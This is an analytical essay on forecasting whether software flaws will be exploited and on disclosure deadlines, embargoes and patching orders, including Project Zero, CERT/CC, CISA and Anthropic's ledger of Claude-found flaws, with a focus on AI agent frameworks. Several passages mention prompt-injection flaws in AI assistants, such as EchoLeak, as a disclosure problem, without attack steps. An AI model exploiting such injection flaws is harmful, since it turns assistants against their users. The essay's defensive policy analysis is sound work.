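For a prompt injection in a hosted assistant, such as EchoLeak, the only open question is usually whether somebody exploited it before the vendor fixed it. Suppose the chance of that is 5%, and an attack would lead to a public report one time in 50. The chance of ever seeing a report is then 0.1%, so a forecaster can safely predict that no catalogue will list the flaw as exploited. The 5% estimate should barely change, however long no report appears.

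### Scoring

One outcome can't show whether a 7% forecast was good. The usual measure is the Brier score, which EPSS's developers also reported. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the flaw is exploited and 0 if not, so lower is better. A 7% forecast scores 0.005 if nobody exploits the flaw and 0.865 if somebody does.

If attackers exploit seven of 100 such flaws within 30 days, forecasting 7% for every flaw gives an average score of 0.065. Forecasting 20% gives 0.082, and forecasting 0% gives 0.070, only slightly worse than forecasting 7%. A forecaster who gave ten flaws a 40% chance and the rest about 3% would score 0.053 if those chances were right. Detecting differences this small takes a lot of flaws.

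Checking calibration, meaning whether attackers exploit about 7% of the flaws forecast at 7%, also takes many flaws. Even if the 7% forecast is correct, attackers would exploit none of 28 such flaws 13% of the time. A hundred flaws would usually be enough to tell 7% from 2%.

One result proves little about a forecast. For example, 131 people on the forecasting site Metaculus predicted how many flaws CISA would add to its catalogue in July 2026 (Metaculus' *How many known vulnerabilities will the U.S. Cybersecurity & Infrastructure Security Agency* (2026)). CISA added 26, according to both Hive Pro's *CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog July 2026* (2026) and Recorded Future's *July 2026 CVE Landscape* (2026). For a question with several bands, the Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the forecast and the outcome in each band.

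SecPod's *What Attackers Actually Exploited* (2026) counts 31, 21 and 23 additions in April, May and June, an average of 25 a month. SOCRadar's *CVE trends* (2026) gives an average of 18.9 a month over 36 months, including July. Either average can serve as a simple baseline, and a Poisson distribution, the standard one for counts of separate events, turns it into probabilities.

| Forecast | 17 or fewer | 18–22 | 23–27 | 28–32 | 33 or more | Score at 26 |
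|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last three months | 6% | 26% | 38% | 23% | 7% | 0.51 |
| Metaculus | 20% | 31% | 27% | 14% | 8% | 0.69 |
| Equal chances | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.80 |
| 36-month average | 39% | 41% | 17% | 3% | 0% | 1.01 |

The crowd's forecast was less accurate than a three-month average, but one month is not enough to rank the methods. If CISA had listed 20 flaws instead of 26, the 36-month average would have scored best at 0.52, followed by the crowd at 0.62 and the three-month average at 0.76. The question also measures what CISA does more than what attackers do. The 26 flaws added in July include a Cisco flaw from 2008 and two flaws in Langflow.

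### What other forecasters have tried

Most published forecasts in this field predict totals, most often the number of new CVEs. Computer Weekly (2026) reports that 2025 ended with 49,972 new CVEs, at the upper edge of FIRST's forecast range, and that FIRST then changed its method.

It is unclear how well the new method is doing. Gamblin gives FIRST's 2026 forecast as 43,757 CVEs and finds that publications from January to April ran 46% above it, mostly because GitHub and VulnCheck were issuing far more CVE numbers. Shaffer and Voicu give FIRST's median as 59,427, and the 20,293 CVEs published in those four months are about a third of that, which is on pace. Gamblin's revised forecast of 65,632 for the year implies about 42,400 by the end of August, but Zero Day Clock counted 57,883. Forecasting the number of exploited flaws as a percentage of new CVEs carries over errors of this size.

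*Certifying Ghosts* extrapolates the speed of attacks instead. It fits a falling curve to the median time to exploitation for each year's flaws, and the curve reaches one day in 2026 and one hour in 2030. Zero Day Clock's forecast reaches one hour three years earlier, and right truncation distorts both forecasts. The more useful result in *Certifying Ghosts* for a forecaster is that 42% of the flaws exploited within a day had an EPSS score below 10%.

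Forecasts for individual flaws are rarer. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Modeling Sparse and Bursty Vulnerability Sightings*, tried to predict the number of sightings of a given flaw over the following days. Sightings include exploit code, scanner rules and social media posts as well as attacks, and the study treats them all alike. SARIMAX, a standard type of time-series model that usually needs 50 to 100 observations, did badly with the 10 to 15 days of data available for a new flaw. It sometimes predicted negative counts, and its prediction ranges could span several orders of magnitude.

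Poisson regression, whose forecasts cannot go below zero, gave steadier results, especially with weekly totals, and so did a simple decay curve for flaws past their peak. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy tested some of these models by hiding the data after 1 November 2025. For one flaw, the Poisson forecast was too high, and the decay curve would have fit better. They judged the fits from plots and report no error scores, so the ranking of methods is tentative. Their method also needs existing sightings, so it could not have helped on the day of the invented advisory.

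Language models can produce such forecasts too. *Polar* (2026) includes a prompt for estimating the chance of exploitation within 30 days, with instructions to use only evidence from before a cutoff date and not to rely on a high CVSS score. The cutoff instruction can't remove what the model learned in training, which may include the attack itself if the flaw is from last year.

### What a fair test would record

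*Compute-Budgeted Exploitability Evidence Graphs for Prospective Vulnerability Triage* (2026) deals with this leak by fixing a decision time for each flaw and admitting only evidence that was visible by then. Reconstructing that evidence later is difficult. Martinuz and Ceravolo rebuilt their data from archives, and for six flaws the current severity details differed from the reconstructed ones, with no record of when they had changed. Saving the evidence at the decision time avoids this problem.

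For agent frameworks, a test could cover every advisory for a fixed list of products from a fixed date, including the dull ones, with a forecast made 24 hours after each advisory. Before the first one, the forecasters would write down which event starts the count, whether a scan or an attempt on a decoy counts as exploitation, and which catalogue they will use to judge the outcome on which day. The catalogue and day matter because catalogues change. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found that one update just before their measurement added 595 entries to their database.

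They would also record who was running decoys of each product and since when. Without that record, a 2% forecast for a product that nobody monitors will look accurate even if attackers are exploiting it. The baselines should be a flat rate for the whole class and the EPSS score at the same hour, with a missing score recorded as missing.

The main obstacle is sample size. If 7% is right for flaws like the invented one, only about seven in 100 would be exploited within 30 days, and a short list of popular frameworks may not have 100 such flaws in a year. Including milder flaws would enlarge the sample faster, but most of them would not be exploited and would add little to the comparison.

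## Disclosure deadlines, embargoes and patching orders

People choose an advisory's date and wording, though forecasters take both as given. In 2026, several organisations that find flaws shortened the time they keep those flaws secret, and the US government gave its agencies less time to patch.

### How long finders wait

Many people who find software flaws set a deadline, a date on which they will publish a flaw whether or not a fix exists. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, did the most to spread the practice. In its FAQ, Project Zero (2019) explains that its researchers had let vendors set the timetable for more than a decade, and that many fixes took over six months and some never came. Under deadlines, one vendor's responses became 40% faster over seven years. Of 2,131 flaws, the team had published only 95 without a patch by July 2025.

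From 2021 Project Zero gave vendors 90 days to release a fix, and if they met the deadline, the team waited 30 days after the fix before publishing details. In an example from its *90+30 policy*, a vendor releases a patch on day 47 and the team publishes the details on day 77. In July 2025 the team also began to announce the affected vendor and product about a week after each report. Willis (2025) explains that the notice contains no technical detail but lets companies that build on the product watch for the fix.

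Silvanovich's *Policy and Disclosure* (2026) replaced these rules on 13 November. Project Zero now publishes details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not it has been fixed. The limit falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Project Zero no longer waits an extra 30 days after a patch, because Silvanovich thinks that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately and that withholding details only gives users a false sense of secrecy. Flaws under attack have a separate seven-day deadline.

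The new rule is stricter for some vendors and more lenient for others. A vendor that patches on day 47 now gets 43 days between patch and publication instead of 30, unless it asks for earlier publication, while one that patches on day 83 gets seven. For now, any vendor that patches before day 60 gains time. From February, only those that patch before day 30 will gain time, and from 2028 none will.

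CERT/CC has long had a shorter limit. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets publication at 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. CERT/CC may publish sooner if attacks have begun, or later if the fix requires a change to a technical standard.

Anthropic's disclosure policy covers flaws that its Claude models find in other people's software. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published three days after Project Zero's change, cut the disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for High and Critical flaws and to 45 for the rest. The new deadlines apply to reports made from 1 January 2027. The full policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, allows a 14-day extension for a maintainer who is making progress and sets a seven-day target for flaws under attack. If a maintainer doesn't answer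 within 15 days, Anthropic takes the report to an outside coordinator.

Anthropic still intends to wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install it. Project Zero has just abandoned that wait. Both believe AI makes attackers more likely to find the same flaws as researchers, but they disagree about how much attackers can learn from a patch.

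Anthropic asks researchers who find a flaw in its products not to reveal even that the flaw exists until the company gives written permission. This leaves the timing largely to the vendor, an arrangement Project Zero abandoned.

### Anthropic's ledger

Since May 2026 Anthropic has kept a public ledger of the flaws it has reported or plans to report. Each entry begins as a hash, a string of characters computed from the finding's details. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but anyone can later check that the published details match it. At launch, the company had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects and knew of patches for 97 (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*).

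Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, complained nearly three weeks later that the ledger had not changed. Ten findings had passed the 90-day limit without publication, and 168 more would reach it within a month. Garrity also argued that the policy contradicted itself. It promised to share details after 90 days or after a patch, whichever came first, but also to wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full details. The new policy keeps both sentences but shortens the periods. The two sentences are compatible if "details" in the first means only a summary, but the policy doesn't specify this.

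In its half-year report, VulnCheck, Garrity's employer, found that the ledger still had its original 1,611 entries and that more than 150 findings were overdue. VulnCheck called the ledger "stalled" and took this as a sign that AI-assisted discovery had been overhyped.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have answered VulnCheck directly, but by 2 November its ledger had grown to 7,349 entries. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew that 629 of those flaws had been patched (Anthropic, 2026). According to IT之家's *AI找漏洞太快* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company's November announcement gives maintainers another 30 days for serious flaws that are past the old limit and still unpublished, and from 1 January 2027 Anthropic will publish the ones that remain unfixed. So VulnCheck was right that the company had missed its own deadlines, though the slow ledger is weak evidence of how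 useful the models are at finding flaws.

The backlog is probably much larger than 150. Every flaw reported by 22 May was more than 160 days old on 2 November. Even if all 629 known patches were for flaws in that group, 967 of its 1,596 flaws would have had no known fix. Some of the 967 may have been patched quietly, and others may not be real flaws, because Anthropic sent 1,129 of the early reports without outside checking, at the maintainers' request. Still, attackers could get details of hundreds of unpatched flaws in January.

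### Orders to patch and duties to report

CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), issued in June, governs how US civilian federal agencies patch the software they run. It replaces a rule that gave nearly every flaw in the KEV catalogue the same deadline. The directive requires agencies to set each deadline according to whether the affected system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is listed in KEV, whether an attack can be automated, and whether it gives the attacker total control.

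According to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), agencies must fix a catalogued flaw that gives attackers total control within three days and check whether somebody has already broken in. The three-day deadline also applies to some flaws outside the catalogue, such as one on a public server that attackers can exploit automatically to gain total control. Most other catalogued flaws get 14 days, some less serious combinations of the four conditions get 60, and a flaw that meets none of the conditions can wait for the next major upgrade. At one large agency, CISA found that 1% of cases fell into the three-day group and over 60% could wait for an upgrade.

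The law blog Inside Privacy reports that, under the accompanying guidance, an agency should work out within two hours of a listing whether it is affected. It should then save evidence before it patches, because patching can destroy traces of an intruder, and finish a report on any break-in within 72 hours. Contractors are bound only if their contracts require it.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products that contain software. As adopted, it gives a manufacturer 24 hours to warn the authorities once it learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, and 72 hours to send a fuller notice. The Act took effect in December 2024, and this reporting duty started in September 2026. The reports aren't public, so they will improve exploitation statistics only if the authorities release figures. HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map* gives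 manufacturers until December 2027 to have a coordinated disclosure policy.

### Agent projects and prompt injection

| Rule | Time limit | Small open-source agent projects | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90 days, falling to 30 by 2028 | Only if the team examines the project | Not mentioned |
| CERT/CC | 45 days | If the centre accepts the report | If the centre accepts the report |
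| Anthropic | 30 or 45 days from 2027 | If Claude finds the flaw | Not mentioned |
| CISA's directive | 3, 14 or 60 days, or next upgrade | Only through agencies that run the software | Only with a CVE number |
| Cyber Resilience Act | 24 and 72 hours for reports | Mainly companies that sell the product | Arguably, for products on sale |

Few of these rules cover a volunteer who maintains an agent framework. In *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, CERT/CC warns that it may decline a valid report because the flaw is minor or its staff are busy. None of the published CVE entries in Anthropic's ledger is for an agent framework, and most are for older software such as wolfSSL, Wireshark and LibreOffice. The European Act, as adopted, exempts open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, though it would presumably cover a company such as IBM, which owns Langflow.

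In practice, whoever finds an agent flaw chooses the disclosure deadline. Tenable went public about one Langflow flaw after three attempts to reach the maintainers, while the Zero Day Initiative waited about six months before disclosing another.

CISA's directive covers only vulnerabilities with CVE numbers, so it leaves out the many OpenClaw advisories that had none. It improves on the old rule for agent software because the three-day deadline can apply to an exposed server without a KEV listing. That would matter for products like Langflow, whose exploited flaws CISA has often listed late or not at all.

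Disclosure deadlines work badly for prompt injection because a maintainer may not be able to finish a fix by a set date. Under a 30-day limit, the EchoLeak method would have been public two to four months before Microsoft's customers were safe, and they would have had nothing to install in the meantime. The best provision for such cases is in Anthropic's policy for patterns that affect many projects at once. Under that policy, the company aims to tell every affected maintainer, and give each the help they need, before it publishes.

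### The case for shorter embargoes

An embargo protects users only while nobody else knows about the flaw. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) attributes the change to the growing likelihood of rediscovery. Garrity found some support for this in the ledger, where several patches were older than Anthropic's report of the flaw. Another group had already found one OpenSSL flaw and supplied a fix.

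Suppose attackers have a 2% chance in any 30 days of finding a flaw that a researcher has already reported. Over a 90-day embargo, the chance is 5.9%. If a 30-day deadline gets a maintainer to fix the flaw in 30 days instead of 90, the risk falls by 3.9 percentage points. If the maintainer still takes 90 days, the flaw is public and unpatched for 60. With an 8% chance of attack in that time, roughly what the worked forecast gives for a serious agent flaw, the total risk rises from 5.9% to 9.8%. The shorter deadline therefore reduces overall risk only if at least half of the maintainers who would otherwise take 90 days speed up. The required share is probably higher, because the forecast is for a patched flaw and attackers would find an unpatched one more attractive.

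Maintainers' past speed gives mixed guidance.

| Flaw | Private report | Fix | Days | With a 30-day deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohttp | 11 August 2026 | 20 August 2026 | 9 | Fixed in time |
| PHP | 24 August 2026 | 21 October 2026 | 58 | Public for 28 days without a fix |
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | May 2025 | 90 to 150 | Public for 60 to 120 days without a fix |
| Ray's missing login | 28 August 2023 | Optional login, 26 November 2025 | 821 | Public for over two years without a fix |
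| Langflow, CVE-2026-0768 | July 2025 | None confirmed | Over a year | Still public without a confirmed fix |

The PHP case is the worrying one, because a 30-day deadline would have put the details online while nearly every PHP site was still vulnerable. Even with Anthropic's 14-day extension, the gap would have been two weeks. But the maintainers had no 30-day deadline and might have moved faster with one. For Ray and the last Langflow flaw, more secrecy would not have helped.

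Vendors told Project Zero that suddenly shortening disclosure deadlines could backfire. Some vendors would give up on deadlines they couldn't meet, and others would fix flaws that had a deadline before more serious flaws that didn't. Silvanovich's response is to shorten the deadlines gradually, which is sensible for large vendors. But a year's notice from Google won't lead a framework with two part-time maintainers to build a faster release process.

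### What holding back detail is worth

A finder can delay publishing how a flaw works even after a fix is out. The argument for waiting is that a ready-made demonstration lets unskilled attackers act at once, while users need weeks to install the fix. A simple model shows how much the delay helps.

Suppose the fix comes out on day 0 and the share of installations without it halves every 30 days, so that on day *t* it is 2^(−t/30). If attackers start on day *a*, the average installation is exposed for

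*E(a) = (30 / ln 2) × 2^(−a/30) = 43.3 × 2^(−a/30) days*

If a disclosure includes full detail, attackers start on day 1 and the average exposure is 42.3 days per installation. If the detail is withheld and attackers need 14 days, the average falls by 11 days to 31.3. If they need only two days, it falls by one day to 41.3.

The reduction in exposure can never exceed the extra time attackers need, however slowly users patch. Even in the favourable case, exposure falls by only about a quarter, and other measures reduce it more.

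| What happens | Attackers need 14 days without detail | Attackers need 2 days without detail |
|---|---|---|
| Full detail on release day | 42.3 | 42.3 |
| Detail held back | 31.3 | 41.3 |
| Detail held back, but the fix is visible six days before release | 36.0 | 47.3 |
| Full detail, and users patch twice as fast | 20.7 | 20.7 |
| Full detail, and half the installations are off the internet | 21.1 | 21.1 |

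The 30-day halving time is an assumption, and real organisations seem to be slower. Tenable cites Verizon's annual breach report, where the median time to fix a flaw fully had risen to 43 days. With a 43-day halving time, holding back detail saves 11.5 days in the slow case and still only one day in the fast case. In older research by Kenna and Cyentia, a typical company fixed 15.5% of its open flaws in a month, which implies a halving time of about four months.

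Verizon also found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of KEV-listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. If the unpatched share kept halving, as the model assumes, it would be close to zero within a year, so the model leaves out people who never patch. If 40% of installations are never patched and the unpatched share of the rest halves every 30 days, the average exposure over a year is 171 days, and holding back detail shortens it by at most 12 days.

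None of these figures is for agent software, and there seems to be no published measurement of how fast its users patch. Reiter and colleagues found far fewer vulnerable Langflow servers than scans could reach, which might mean that most owners had updated, but the counts use different methods. To measure patching speed, somebody would have to scan the same servers every week after an advisory and record each one's version.

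### The case for full detail at once

The model includes only attackers' use of published vulnerability details, but defenders use them too. Project Zero argues that attackers soon learn all the details anyway by studying patches, while defenders lack the resources to do the same analysis for each product they run. If a finder publishes the details, administrators can check that a fix works, write rules that block or detect attacks, and decide how urgent the patch is.

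In the model, which gives only rough values, publishing at once adds one exposed day out of 42 with two-day attackers. The published detail makes up for that day if it lets 2.3% of unpatched installations block the attack, and publishing at once is better if more can. With 14-day attackers, the share needed rises to 26%. The argument for full detail is therefore strong if AI has made attackers fast and weak otherwise.

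Whether defenders reach even 2.3% depends on someone acting on the detail in an advisory. CrowdSec took 136 days after the advisory to have a detection rule for Langflow's CVE-2026-33497, even though the advisory included a demonstration. Its rule for CVE-2026-21445 took 89 days. Sysdig had decoys for CVE-2026-33017 much sooner. Security firms probably build rules when they expect attacks, so detail alone doesn't guarantee detection.

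The model also treats each exposed day as equally dangerous. But if one attacker scans the whole internet in an afternoon, the harm depends on how many servers are unpatched that day. That share would be 98% on day 1, 95% on day 2 and 72% on day 14. Holding back detail would then spare about a quarter of installations from a single sweep by slow attackers, but only 2% from a sweep by fast ones.

### Fixes prepared in private

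An attacker who reads code changes doesn't need an advisory. In the model, if a fix is visible six days before its release, attackers who need two days to exploit the flaw have four days in which nobody can patch, and average exposure rises from 41.3 days to 47.3. The cohttp fix was public for exactly six days before release. If attackers really are that fast, keeping the fix private until release would have reduced exposure by about six days per installation, compared with one day for holding back the detail.

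Many projects could do this by developing the fix in a private copy of the repository and publishing the code, the release and the advisory together. Many Java maintainers instead fix flaws in public without mentioning security. This is a poor substitute, because an attacker can now use a language model to check whether each change fixes a security flaw. Project Zero treats a public source-code patch as roughly equal to disclosure, even if it isn't labelled as a security change.

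An embargo means fewer people check the fix, and a failed fix leaves users worse off than a late one. Langflow's supposed fix in version 1.8.2 failed in this way. Letting more people into the embargo helps with review but makes leaks more likely. Project Zero refuses to share its reports with affected third parties because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks and slower patches.

Early notices without detail, like Project Zero's, carry a smaller version of the same risk. Project Zero thinks that naming a product doesn't help attackers. That is surely true of Windows, but the name of a library with only a few thousand lines narrows the search a great deal, though Madhavapeddy's agent also had information about the part of the code and the kind of flaw. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Willison's view that open source needs new processes if exploits can appear this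 fast. Madhavapeddy's answer is to patch and release faster, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026).

### Safe defaults

If a new installation accepts connections only from its own machine, outside attackers can't reach its flaws. This protects users however fast attackers move, even users who never patch, and it works against unreported flaws. In the model, taking half the installations off the internet halves exposure, nearly twice the largest reduction from withholding vulnerability details.

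The agent incidents show where safer defaults help and where they fall short. PraisonAI's flaw was an unsafe default, so a safe one would have removed it. Ray's missing login stayed dangerous for years mainly because deployment templates exposed the dashboard. But requiring a login by default would not have protected Marimo's users, because the terminal ignored the login they had set up, or Langflow's in March, because visitors were meant to run public agents without one. Keeping both tools off the public network by default would be more useful, though some users would still override that setting so that colleagues could connect.

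Changing a default also reaches only new installations and people who upgrade, so many exposed Ray clusters may stay open. Administrators can still act on their own. *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (deSouza, 2026) recommends that companies reduce what they expose, patch public systems automatically, and agree in advance on emergency steps such as cutting off public access. Google's security business, which deSouza heads, sells help with these measures, but the advice also follows from the model.

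### Whether the detail mattered for agent software

Langflow's CVE-2026-33017 is the clearest case of an advisory that helped attackers. The advisory included a working demonstration that was public for four weeks before users could patch, so the unpatched share stayed at 100% and the model's halving had not begun. Publishing the advisory on 14 April, alongside the fixed version, would have kept the demonstration from attackers for another 29 days. Removing only the demonstration would have delayed attackers less, because they could still have learned from the advisory which feature ran visitors' code.

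The demonstration probably sped up attacks on Marimo by minutes or hours. The patch adds a login check to the terminal, so anyone who compared the two versions, or read that the terminal lacked a check, would know how to attack it. PraisonAI's advisory had to say that the login check was off by default so that administrators would know to turn it on. Ray's maker had already explained publicly that the dashboard runs whatever people send it.

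The detail in a disclosure doesn't by itself determine how quickly attackers exploit a flaw, as the slower Langflow flaws showed. But no agent incident here clearly resembles the 14-day case. The two-day column, or something faster, is the better guide for missing login checks and code execution by design. Most attackers might still need weeks to exploit a memory error in a model server, and in that case the older practice of waiting could gain 11 days.

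A three-day patching order wouldn't have stopped the first attacker in either Langflow or Marimo. In the model, it would still have cut an installation's exposure from about 42 days to two, and the required search for intruders covers the days before the patch is installed. An agency could presumably have met such an order for Langflow in March only by switching the program off.

### Studies of disclosure and attacks

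Studies by Arora and colleagues, Mitra and Ransbotham, and Bilge and Dumitraş suggest that publishing a flaw leads to more attacks, or earlier ones. Some of the surge that Bilge and Dumitraş measured may come from better detection, because vendors usually add detection for an attack only once the flaw is public. All three studies predate AI exploit writing. They also compare disclosed with undisclosed flaws, so they don't show the added effect of publishing a demonstration along with a description.

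Project Zero, however, sees no substantial difference in how often attackers reuse flaws it published unfixed at the deadline and flaws it published after a patch. It says this is because most of its reports cover one link in a chain of flaws, and an attacker would need to do much more work to complete the chain. It adds that attackers who do reuse public flaws prefer "design flaws and logic bugs" that need little extra research. Most of the exploited flaws in agent software are of that kind, so Project Zero's reassurance doesn't apply to them.

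An experiment could measure how much withholding a demonstration reduces exploitation. A coordinator who handles many reports could publish some advisories with a demonstration and others, chosen at random, without one for 30 days, and compare how many flaws in each group were exploited. Reliably showing that withholding halves the rate would take about 630 flaws in each group for serious agent flaws, which have a 7% chance of exploitation within 30 days. It would take about 7,800 in each group for ordinary flaws, where the chance is 0.6%. Only an organisation that reports thousands of flaws could run the larger version. Anthropic, which had reported 5,087 by November, is one of the few that might be able to.
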